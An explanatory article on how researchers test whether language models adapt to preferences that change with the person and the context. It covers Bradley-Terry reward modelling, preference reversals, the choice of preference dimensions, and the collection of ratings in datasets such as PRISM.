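# Testing whether language models follow preferences that change with the person and the context

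## What it means for a preference to depend on the person or the context

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers improve such models largely by showing people two replies and asking which they like better. This method assumes that one reply is better, but for many prompts, which one is better depends on who is asking and why. People differ in taste, and the same person wants different things on different days. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models choose or write a different answer when the person or the situation changes.

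The better answer to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" depends on who is asking and what they need it for. Someone planning a children's party wants a joke, perhaps that somebody ordered too much blue paint and had to put it somewhere, while someone revising for a physics exam wants a derivation. Air molecules scatter sunlight with an intensity proportional to 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength, so blue light at 450 nanometres scatters about six times as strongly as red light at 700. *A Review on the Properties and Nature of Light* (2026) presents this relation as Rayleigh's law. Violet light scatters even more strongly than blue, so a good derivation also has to explain why the sky is not violet. According to *What Color is the Sky (for a non-human)?* (2026), some mixture of pure blue and white light excites the human cones exactly as skylight does, but no mixture of violet and white does.

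### Comparisons and scores

A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect many of these judgments and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to give answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An LLM judge is a general language model that is prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two, without special training for the task.

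The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write it as

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the joke scores 1.5 and the derivation 1.0, the difference is 0.5, and the chance that a rater prefers the joke is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 62%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

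The formula has a place for the prompt and for the answers. It has none for the person or the occasion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, change this by making the score depend on the asker's intent i instead of the bare prompt:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | i) = σ(u(i, y₁) − u(i, y₂)).

On this view a prompt is only a partial statement of an intent, and the rater fills in the rest before choosing.

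### Shift and reversal

With the intent in the formula, a change of preference becomes a change in the difference between the two answers' scores. Suppose that at a party for six-year-olds the joke scores 1.5 higher than the derivation, which gives it an 82% chance of winning. For twelve-year-olds, the lead might shrink to 0.5, which gives the joke a 62% chance. This is a preference shift, though the joke is still the more likely winner. For the physics exam, the difference might be −2, which leaves the joke a 12% chance. This shift is large enough to count as a preference reversal, because the derivation is now the more likely winner. A test that records only which answer is preferred would detect the reversal but miss the smaller shift. Reversals are also easier to test, because a model that ignores the context must get one of the two cases wrong.

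Preferences can vary in three ways. Two people may differ in the same situation, as when one physics teacher likes to open a lesson with a joke and a colleague does not. One person may differ between contexts, wanting jokes while planning a party on Saturday but not while preparing for an exam on Monday. One person may also change over time, and find the paint joke tiresome next year even with the same guests and the same cake. Testing for these requires separate comparisons between people, situations and dates. The comparison between dates must also allow for people whose answers vary even though they haven't changed their minds.

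In ordinary training data, all three look the same because each appears as opposite votes on the same pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity, the objective the rater was told to judge by, and the day of the week or month of the year.

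*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines how often individual raters disagreed in two datasets built mostly from real user requests. In MultiPref, which had four raters per pair of answers, about 39% of 10,000 pairs showed diverging preferences. In HelpSteer2, which had three to five, 24% of 12,000 did. The researchers read samples of the split votes and assigned causes, often several to a pair. Length and level of detail were a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Technical depth was a factor in 10% of the cases from each dataset, including one pair of explanations of Schrödinger's cat. Errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

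So most of the disagreement is probably not carelessness. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, make the same distinction between legitimate variation and annotation error, such as a misclick or a misread instruction. They object that the major public preference datasets erase legitimate variation by using one rater or one consensus label. The figures on causes deserve some caution, though, because they rest on the researchers' reading of the pairs, and three of the researchers who labelled the same examples agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). We also can't tell from a split vote whether the raters have different tastes or pictured different askers. Two raters with identical tastes would split over the sky answers if one imagined a child asking and the other imagined a student.

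### Basic and non-basic judgments

*The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1967), calls a value judgment "basic" to a person if no conceivable revision of factual assumptions would make that person revise it. Other value judgments are "non-basic" and depend on circumstances. Putnam (2004) quotes Sen's examples in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. Someone who says that a rise in national income means a better economic situation is making a non-basic judgment if they would no longer say so were the poor to become poorer and the rich a lot richer. Not killing is a basic judgment for a person who would not regard killing a human being as justifiable in any factual situation.

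Pitis and colleagues apply the distinction to comparisons of answers, and argue that many, perhaps most, of these comparisons are non-basic. The better reply to a technical question may depend on the user's education, to a medical question on whether the user is a doctor, and to an etiquette question on where the user lives. Prompts are short and leave these details out. In the sky example, a preference for the joke is non-basic if you would choose differently for an exam candidate.

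The "perhaps most" claim rests on an argument, not a count, and it is easy to defend if any circumstance is allowed. Lovera Nieto (2022), in *Elucidating the Role of Value Judgments in Normative Economics*, notes that for Sen the revised facts need not be probable. By that standard, even the preference for correct arithmetic over wrong arithmetic is non-basic, since a teacher collecting examples of bad answers would choose the wrong one. A test needs to establish whether an ordinary circumstance reverses the choice, and Pitis and colleagues accordingly named their collection of test items "reasonable preference reversal".

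Sen also concluded that some judgments can be shown to be non-basic, but none can be shown to be basic. Asking people whether a judgment is basic settles little, because nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance. Checking circumstances one at a time may turn up a reversal, but if it does not, the next one still might. Likewise, for answers to prompts, a single context can show that a preference depends on context, but a long run of contexts without effect does not prove that it is independent of context.

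A different context also doesn't refute a judgment that states its own condition. Lovera Nieto gives the example "On summer days, I should put on sunscreen", which is consistent with different advice for winter. Similarly, "for a physics exam, the derivation is better" can be true even if the derivation is a worse choice at a children's party. Changing that judgment takes a further fact about the exam, such as that the question is worth one mark and there are twenty seconds left. Adding context narrows a judgment, but may never make it so specific that no further fact could change it.

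Sen's idea does not fully fit the testing of models, because a judgment is "basic" only relative to one person's value system. Two people who agree on every fact and still choose different answers may each hold a basic judgment. Pitis and colleagues count the user's identity as part of the context, which stretches the idea to cover differences between people. One test format can then handle differences between situations and between people, but treating them alike obscures a practical difference. A sentence can convey the situation ("this is for an exam"), whereas taste often has to be learned from what a person chooses, since, as Barreto and colleagues observe, people often cannot fully articulate why they prefer one thing to another.

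### What one shared score does to a divided group

Suppose half the raters want the joke and half want the derivation. The single pair of scores that best fits their votes is a tie, which predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers the joke. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the same case with a formal and a casual answer, where the shared score averages the two users' preferences and satisfies neither user. A system that must choose one of the two answers for everyone will please half the users. Barreto and colleagues give an example with a split of 51% to 49%. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, and choosing at random in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

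They also use a game to measure what is lost by ignoring who the user is. A player picks one of two answers, a joke or an alternative, and then a randomly chosen user either likes the pick or doesn't. If z(h) is the chance that user h prefers the joke, and E is the average over users, the player's best chance of success is max(E z(h), 1 − E z(h)). If the player sees the user before picking, the best chance is E max(z(h), 1 − z(h)), which is never smaller. For example, suppose half the users are party planners, who prefer the joke 90% of the time, and half are exam candidates, who prefer it 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so a player who picks before seeing the user succeeds half the time, while one who sees the user first can succeed 90% of the time. The remaining 10% comes from each user's own inconsistency, which knowing who is asking can't remove.

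When everybody agrees, personalising gains nothing. Barreto and colleagues show that a reward model that can tell users apart may then need more training examples to reach the same error as one that cannot. The limit of one half applies only to a choice between two fixed answers. An assistant that writes its own reply could ask what the answer is for, or give the joke first and then the physics.

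With more than two answers, the pooled score can even contradict the majority's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. Suppose a dull encyclopaedia paragraph is added to the two sky answers, and 55% of raters rank them joke, derivation, paragraph, while 45% rank them derivation, paragraph, joke. The joke beats each rival 55% of the time, an average of 55%. The derivation beats the joke only 45% of the time but always beats the paragraph, an average of 72.5%. The derivation therefore gets the higher score, although most raters prefer the joke to it. Pooled scores can do harm when the hidden context is something like income. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off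 customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but greatly harms the students who need it.

In practice, reward models favour one answer even when a group is evenly divided and the formula predicts a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained several on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and also examined two of the strongest reward models then available. The models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where raters diverged as on pairs where they agreed. Training on the majority vote explains some of this, because it treats a three-to-one vote as unanimous. But the pattern held when the researchers trained on every individual vote. The LLM judges they studied also kept picking a winner where people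 disagreed, and so gave lower scores to models that asked the user for clarification.

### Kinds of context and the abilities they call on

A test has to put the missing information somewhere. It can take four forms.

| Kind of context | What it contains | For the sky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A short statement of what a good answer should do | "Explains the physics exactly" |
| Scenario | A description of the situation behind the prompt, from which the reader must infer the criterion | A father is writing riddle cards for his daughter's seventh birthday |
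| User profile | A written description of one person's tastes, for use across many prompts | "Enjoys wordplay, dislikes equations" |
| Interaction history | The person's earlier conversations or choices | Five earlier science questions, with the funnier answer chosen each time |

The forms differ in how much the model must infer. With a criterion, the model is told almost directly which response is better. A scenario requires it to reason about what the father needs. A profile may contain nothing relevant to the prompt, and a history contains no explicit statement of preference. All nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested in 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, chose the right answer more often when given a criterion than when given the matching scenario.

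Pitis and colleagues mathematically separate the ability to judge when the context is given from the ability to infer the preference from evidence. A model's error in the score difference is at most its error when it has the true context plus the change in its estimate when it uses a guessed context instead. In the exam example, the true difference was −2. If a model estimates −1.5 when it knows about the exam and +1.5 when it wrongly guesses a party, its total error with the wrong guess is 3.5, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 3 from the guess. Better judgment would hardly help this model, because most of its error comes from failing to work out who is asking.

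Tests of inference therefore withhold the description of the person and supply evidence such as their past choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) starts from example choices that share one unstated criterion. The examples come from other prompts, so they are evidence about the criterion, not direct judgments of the pair being tested. For example, someone who picked the funnier explanations of gravity and rust will probably want the paint joke. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check on whether a model uses such evidence, which is to reverse the user's earlier choices without changing the text of the answers and see whether the prediction reverses too. In 2024 experiments by Pitis and colleagues, their own seven-billion-parameter reward model matched the preferences of five synthetic users 53% of the time with no context, 76% with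 profiles that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from only 32 choices, and 80% with the true profiles. GPT-4 Turbo had also invented the users and labelled their preferences, so real people's preferences may well be harder to infer.

The third ability is writing an answer that fits, which a model may lack even if it has the other two. For example, it may recognise the derivation as the right answer for the exam but get the part about violet wrong when it has to write the answer itself. The user receives the written answer, so a ranking of models for a particular user has to consider what they write. *PairPref* (2026) tests choosing and writing on the same material. It keeps a person's preference and request fixed and varies the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version and be set aside in the other. In one track the model picks among four candidate replies, and in the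 other it writes its own. The written replies then have to be graded, and an LLM judge that overlooks the situation can wrongly mark down an answer that fits.

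## Choosing the preference dimensions, from humour to rigour

People's tastes differ in more ways than any test can cover, so whoever builds a test must first choose its preference dimensions. A preference dimension is a named quality that people want in different amounts, such as humour, rigour or brevity. Correct spelling doesn't qualify, because hardly anybody wants more mistakes. The chosen dimensions limit what the test can find. For example, a test that varies only length and formality can't detect that a model jokes with exam candidates who don't want humour.

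*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies preferences by whether the user states them or the system must infer them, and by which aspect of the user they concern. A list of dimensions needs only the second classification, because a preference for humour is the same whether a user asks for a joke or repeatedly picks the funnier answer.

### A broad list from a language model

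For the reasonable preference reversal dataset (RPR), Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 categories in which people's preferences might differ. Some concern style, such as "Formality and Tone" and "Humor and Entertainment Value". Others concern standards, such as "Scientific Rigor", or subject matter, such as "Sustainability" and "Crisis Management".

A category is too broad to settle which of two answers is better, so each test item uses a criterion that must be "significantly more specific" than its category. For "Detail and Elaboration", the researchers' instructions allow "Elaborates by using a specific example" but not "Provides a detailed response". One reader might judge the broad version by counting words while another looks for an example, just as raters interpret "helpful" differently. The rule also excludes superficial criteria such as "level of detail", which a judge could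 apply by always picking the longer text.

The two criteria in a pair must also be orthogonal, meaning that they concern different qualities instead of opposite ends of one quality. A criterion from "Clarity and Conciseness" must not be paired with one from "Detail and Elaboration", because a model that could measure only length would then get both halves of the item right. An answer at the low end of a quality is also often just a bad answer. Pairing "rigorous" with "not rigorous" compares the derivation of the sky's colour with a worse derivation, while pairing "rigorous" with "makes a child laugh" compares it with a good joke. Pitis and colleagues require both answers to be of high quality, and each criterion to be one that a fair number of people would adopt.

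One of their items asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favours verified nutritional facts and history, and the other favours the economic impact on the food industry. Both criteria are specific, and an essay can be good by either. But a student who wants the economics is asking for a different subject, which is not the same as having a different taste. A model that does well on this item has followed an instruction about content, and might still fail to follow a preference for dry wit.

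The ban on plain length and detail also excludes one of the most ordinary things people disagree about. Length and detail often split the votes in the *Diverging Preferences* study, so a test that follows RPR's rules needs a separate set of items for them.

Pitis and colleagues meant the 40 categories to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, but they are neither. "User-Friendliness" is hard to tell from "User Experience", and "Innovativeness" from "Creativity and Originality". Accuracy appears as "Factual Accuracy", "Historical Accuracy" and "Predictive Accuracy", and arguably as "Scientific Rigor", while humour has a single entry. If a test draws evenly from the categories, accuracy gets three or four times the weight of humour, though nobody chose that weighting. Scores by category are also hard to interpret, since one weakness can show up under several names. The list also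 omits "Completeness and Accuracy", which the instructions give as an example of a category.

### Five graded dimensions of style

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, takes a much smaller set of dimensions from linguistics. Its five dimensions draw on Douglas Biber's work on register, the variety of language people use in a particular kind of situation, such as a contract or a chat between friends. Each dimension has five named levels.

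| Level | Formality | Conciseness | Technicality | Objectivity | Structural coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | casual | terse | layman | highly subjective | fragmented |
| 2 | informal | concise | accessible | subjective | loose |
| 3 | neutral | moderate | semi-technical | balanced | organized |
| 4 | formal | detailed | technical | objective | well-structured |
| 5 | highly formal | verbose | highly specialized | strictly objective | rigorous |

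A style profile is a choice of one level on each dimension, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 profiles. Every prompt gets four answers with four different profiles. To keep them apart, Zhou and Li use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in level:

d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₅ − b₅|.

The distance between two profiles ranges from 0 to 20, and Zhou and Li require at least 8 between any two of the four. One of their prompts asks what "armed robbery" means. A highly formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, verbose one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. These profiles differ by 4 levels in formality and 4 in conciseness, so they meet the minimum regardless of the other three dimensions. Two random profiles differ by 1.6 levels on each of the five dimensions on average, for a total of 8, so the rule removes pairs that are closer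 than average, for which no request could make one answer clearly better.

Because the levels are graded, a researcher can test how large a difference must be for a model to detect it. The distance is only a rough measure of that difference because it treats every step as equal. Two answers that differ by two levels on each of four dimensions also score 8, but most readers would probably find the legal definition and the workshop talk further apart. When answers differ in several ways, a correct choice also doesn't show which difference the model used, since it could have identified the workshop answer by length alone.

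The set also includes levels that few people would want. People ask for detailed answers, but few ask for verbose ones, and fewer still for fragmented ones. The set has no dimension for humour or empathy.

### Categories from people's own words

A researcher can instead start from what people say they want. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) takes such statements from two datasets. In HelpSteer2, raters explained why they preferred one answer to another. In PRISM, participants described in a survey, before talking to the models, how an AI should behave in general. A language model rewrote each statement as a short principle, and a clustering program then grouped principles with similar meanings. The researcher still controls how detailed the list is by setting how similar two principles must be to share a group.

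The written reasons matter because a choice alone can have several explanations. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply says the model doesn't speak that language and asks for English. The other is longer, names the two words the model can't interpret and asks for more context. The raters preferred the longer reply, and their comments explained that the short one's tone was a little snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the votes might think the raters wanted more detail.

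Bell and colleagues also counted how often certain themes came up in each dataset, by searching for lists of keywords.

| Theme | HelpSteer2 comments | PRISM survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Direct | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safe | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethical | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fair | 0.7% | 11.5% |

Tone comes up seven times as often in PRISM. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the question people were asked. Someone comparing two answers mentions how they differ, so politeness doesn't come up if both are polite. Someone describing an ideal assistant lists whatever matters to them, including things that current models nearly always do. A list drawn from the comments would therefore leave out much that people care about, while a list drawn from the survey would include much that rarely distinguishes two answers.

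The wording is probably not the whole explanation, because different people answered the two questions. The keyword counts are also crude. The list for tone includes "kind", so a remark about "this kind of answer" counts as a remark about tone. No list includes a word for humour, so the counts can't show how many people want it.

Asking people whether they want a quality is even less informative. Bell and colleagues had 50 participants rate single principles on a five-point scale, and all 20 principles averaged above 4 for personal agreement. Both "Prioritize natural and authentic expression over rigid structural constraints" and "Use clearer structure with paragraphs and elaboration" scored well. People will endorse almost any good quality when they don't have to give up another for it. To find out where tastes differ, a researcher has to make people choose between two answers and say why.

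### Stable traits and passing aims

A preference on a single dimension, such as brevity, can come from a lasting trait or from the current situation. One person always likes short answers, while another wants one now because their train leaves in four minutes. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the person's lasting traits from the situation, which it calls the episode. In its example, one user is making a decision at work and another is shopping online. Both prefer concise, direct answers, and the method treats these choices as signs of the same taste for efficiency.

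One method uses no predefined dimensions, on the grounds that a fixed list limits what a model can represent and builds in the researchers' assumptions. It turns each of a user's past choices into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a learned table that all users share. It then combines the user's entries with the current episode to predict the next choice. When the episode was unlike anything in the user's history, accuracy fell by 0.043, compared with 0.178 and 0.144 for two methods that describe the user in words.

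The overall gain was modest. On choices from PRISM, whose 1,500 participants come from 75 countries, an LLM judge using the method was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% when it had no information about the user. The learned entries also have no names, so a tester who finds that a model fails on entry 17 can't tell whether the model has trouble with humour or brevity, and can't write a criterion from the entry. The distinction between traits and aims is still useful for a list of named dimensions, because a test can include the same dimension once as a trait, such as a general dislike of equations, and once as an aim, such as filling a riddle card by Saturday.

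### Humour

Tastes in humour vary, but people struggle to agree on what is funny even when that is the only question. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made joke writing a task in 2026. The systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, for instance about a given headline. SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), the task's web page, invited anyone on the internet to vote for the funnier of two jokes. The organisers supplied no labelled examples, partly because humour is diverse.

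Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 37 teams took part and that a simple prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for first place in every subtask. The jokes may have been equally good, but pooled votes could also produce a tie if different people preferred different jokes.

In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) argue that picking the joke a given audience will like is harder than writing jokes. Their system ranked first in English and Chinese. They had a language model describe how the jokes in each pair differed, and reduced the descriptions to 17 features, such as dark humour, exaggeration and wordplay. Then they trained a program to predict votes from these features and tested it on other groups of voters. The version trained on Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on Reddit jokes, but only 52% and 51% of the time on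 two other collections, hardly better than guessing. The version trained on one of those collections, which used paid raters, did better on the Reddit jokes (72%) than on its own (64%).

Some features, such as a clear punchline, helped in all three groups, so their tastes partly overlap. It is uncertain how much of the remaining difference comes from the audience, because the jokes differed as well as the voters, and Reddit votes also depend on how many people see a joke. Agreement is also limited within a single group. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite data on puns in which raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.49.

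Disagreement of this kind is useful for testing changing preferences if it comes from taste. For an earlier competition, *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 texts, and asked teams to predict which texts would get widely spread ratings. This was harder than detecting humour. Texts with widely spread ratings are good candidates for test items, since a joke that everyone likes equally doesn't reveal differences in taste.

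"Humour" also covers several tastes. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026), in *Cards Against LLMs*, gave five models rounds from a party game in which the player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Pairs of models picked the same card 21% to 45% of the time. All five chose cards with bodily humour more often than people did (24% to 40% of picks, against 21%) and political cards less often. Always picking the most popular card matched the player only 19% of the time, so overall popularity is a poor guide to one player's choice.

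Fettach and colleagues found no clear difference in these match rates between demographic groups, though they had too few players to detect small differences. The groups may still laugh at different things, because a model can match two groups' choices equally rarely even when the groups choose different cards.

It also matters who tells the joke and to whom. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), human raters scored jokes from a privileged speaker to a marginalised listener 0.78 points lower for acceptance, on a scale of 1 to 5. A criterion that only asks for a funny answer doesn't specify any of this. Criteria such as "includes a pun on a colour" or "uses dry understatement" are much easier to judge, and a scenario can specify the audience.

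### Dimensions on which few people want less

Factual accuracy is in RPR's list, but it makes an awkward preference dimension. False statements are sometimes appropriate, as in the paint joke, which nobody at the party takes for physics. But someone who wants an explanation rarely has good reason to prefer a less accurate one. RPR's orthogonality rule avoids asking for errors outright. Even so, if one answer is accurate and the other contains a mistake, a model that always picks the accurate one is behaving sensibly, and the test would mark it wrong half the time. It is better to require both answers to be accurate and vary something else. Zhou and Li do this for mathematics and code, where they check correctness separately from style.

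Accuracy still needs to be checked when a model writes its own answers, because following a harmless preference can introduce errors. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) repeated questions that models had answered correctly, this time with a relevant preference in the prompt. GPT-4.1 then got 5% of them wrong, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, got 26% wrong. On short questions about common misconceptions, requests for clarity and brevity reduced accuracy the least, while requests for background or practical examples reduced it more. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, a request for brevity could lead the model to skip steps it needed.

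A milder version of the problem affects politeness and, often, thoroughness. *APM* (2026) warns that a model whose answers are long, polite and cautious by default can score well without learning anything about the user. A model can also appear personalised by relying on stereotypes about who likes which style. *APM* therefore links the attributes of simulated users to their preferences at random, so that neither habit helps. The simplest precaution when choosing dimensions is to check that a fair number of people want each end of a dimension.

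### Coding the two sky answers

Under RPR's scheme, the joke about the surplus blue paint belongs to "Humor and Entertainment Value", and a suitable criterion is "gives a silly cause that a six-year-old could repeat". The derivation belongs to "Scientific Rigor", with the criterion "derives the colour from the way scattering depends on wavelength, and accounts for violet". Both criteria are much narrower than their categories, and they are not opposites. Another annotator might reasonably put the derivation under "Technical Complexity" or "Pedagogical Effectiveness", which would change the scores for each category but not the item itself.

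RMGAP's scheme has no category to choose, only levels. One plausible coding is this.

| Dimension | Joke | Derivation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | casual (1) | formal (4) | 3 |
| Conciseness | terse (1) | detailed (4) | 3 |
| Technicality | layman (1) | technical (4) | 3 |
| Objectivity | subjective (2) | strictly objective (5) | 3 |
| Structural coherence | organized (3) | rigorous (5) | 2 |

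The distance is 14, above the minimum of 8. The objectivity rating is uncertain because the joke presents an invented fact as true. If a coder rates the joke "balanced", the distance drops to 13.

A third answer might be "I reckon it's just what sunlight does up there." Like the joke, it is casual, terse, non-technical, subjective and organised enough for one sentence, so its distance from the joke is 0. RMGAP's dimensions therefore can't separate a joke from a dull remark, but RPR's criterion can. Those dimensions are more useful for a plain-language explanation for a curious adult, which would be at level 2 for technicality, two levels below the derivation. RPR's criteria have no levels, so they could only accept or reject it. A sixth dimension for humour would fill the gap in RMGAP, but coders would then have to agree on how funny each joke is, which is harder than agreeing on whether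 it contains a pun.

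## Collecting preferences from people and from simulated users

A list of dimensions describes only how tastes might differ, so researchers also show answers to people, or to a language model simulating a person, and record which answers they prefer. The way researchers ask about these preferences limits what they can learn.

### Forced choices, ties and scales

The simplest format is a forced choice, in which a rater sees the paint joke and the derivation and must pick one. This is quick, and the result can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry formula. But a rater who doesn't care also has to pick, and that vote looks the same as a firm preference. If the same rater picks the other answer next week, the switch looks like a change of taste.

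Raters are often indifferent between two answers. In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), trained raters could choose "neutral", and did so for 44% of comparisons on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. Xu and colleagues argue that ties are information and not noise. Several raters calling two answers equal is different from half of them preferring each answer.

However, people use a tie option at very different rates. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) examines aesthetic judgments in which some raters never declared a tie and others did so up to 26% of the time. Raters who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Their ties may have hidden real differences in quality, or they may have had unusual tastes, which a test of varying tastes shouldn't treat as a fault.

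A scale from "much better" through "about the same" to "much worse" can show a preference shift that stops short of a reversal. The labels seem to reflect real differences in strength of preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged answers based on their own memories and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same side in 74% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", though with 75 comparisons the gap could be chance.

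Strength labels can also be checked without asking anyone twice. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes holding back one rater's judgment and testing whether it agrees with the other raters more often when they report stronger preferences. The held-back judgment must not be part of the pooled label, because comparing the pooled label with the votes that formed it gave 100% agreement at every strength except a tie, which is no evidence that the strength labels are accurate. Even when done properly, the check is limited for personal tastes, because someone can strongly want a joke that no other rater wants.

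One rater may say "slightly" where another would say "much", so *ResponseRank* (2025) compares stated strengths only within the same rater's judgments. The problem is worse when people score answers one at a time. In the aesthetic study, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and one rater gave the extreme scores 10% of the time while another did so 81% of the time. Rankings from pairwise comparisons also correlated better with the consensus than rankings from individual scores did (0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87). But Xu and colleagues warn that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive answers, and recommend collecting several kinds of feedback. For reversal pairs, a five-point comparison with a middle option is probably the best compromise, since the researcher can keep only the pairs on which a rater clearly prefers one answer in each context.

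### How many answers, whose prompts and how much from each person

When a rater picks the best of four answers, the choice gives three pairwise preferences, since the winner beats each of the others. The rater reads only two more answers than when choosing between two, and is more likely to find one they want. The gain is smaller for a reversal pair, because if the rater picks a third answer, we don't learn whether they prefer the joke or the derivation.

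Raters can bring their own prompts or judge answers to prompts that the researchers set. People know what they want from their own questions, whereas a rater without children has to imagine what a father asking for riddle cards needs. But when everyone asks something different, differences in ratings may come from the questions rather than from the raters' preferences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. If men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 knows little about them, men will seem to dislike GPT-4, even if men and women would rate any given answer alike. Set prompts remove this problem, because everyone judges the same items.

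People's reasons help to interpret their votes, as the comments on the "flurk" replies did. But giving reasons takes time, and people may invent a tidy explanation afterwards. Reasons also don't settle whether a dissenting vote was a mistake. Xu and colleagues report that reasons put a disagreement in context but don't fully separate error from real variation.

A study of how one person's taste changes with the situation needs far more judgments from each rater than a study of what a population likes on average. If someone picks the funny answer about half the time, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 22 percentage points after 19 independent forced choices and about 12 after 67. If the 67 choices are split evenly between parties and exams, each context gets about 33, and the margin for each grows to about 17 points.

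Publishing only an average hides disagreement within a group, just as a single shared score does. Five votes for "joke much better" and five for "derivation much better" average out to "about the same", and readers can't recover the individual votes from that average. Xu and colleagues call for releasing each rater's labels, and point out that HelpSteer2 first came with only mean scores and later added the individual ones. The main objection is privacy. PRISM links each rating to a pseudonym and a detailed profile, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains because the conversations are often sensitive.

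### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They paid the 1,500 crowdworkers who took part £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The British and American samples roughly match their countries' populations in age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies cover other countries. The sample as a whole still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English.

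Each participant was meant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. These two answers were more alike than the opening ones, and their scores were closer. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers.

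Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because a researcher can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, and because a slider can show how strongly someone prefers an answer. They accept that the slider is more demanding and adds noise, and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's.

The survey collects information that the ratings don't. Besides the descriptions of how an AI should behave, it covers participants' background, values and experience with language models. Participants also rated how important various qualities are. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100, so these hardly distinguish one person from another. Whether a model should reflect the user's values averaged 54, and answers varied widely (standard deviation 26).

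After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had mattered to their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with their survey ratings. Differences in topic, models or question wording may explain part of this, but the weak correlation is a reason not to build a user profile from a questionnaire alone.

PRISM gives good evidence that people's preferences differ. Kirk and colleagues found groups of near-identical prompts from different participants, such as "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious people. Ratings still differed between people when the question was the same. In the American sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random. The models were from 2023, so the ranking is out of date.

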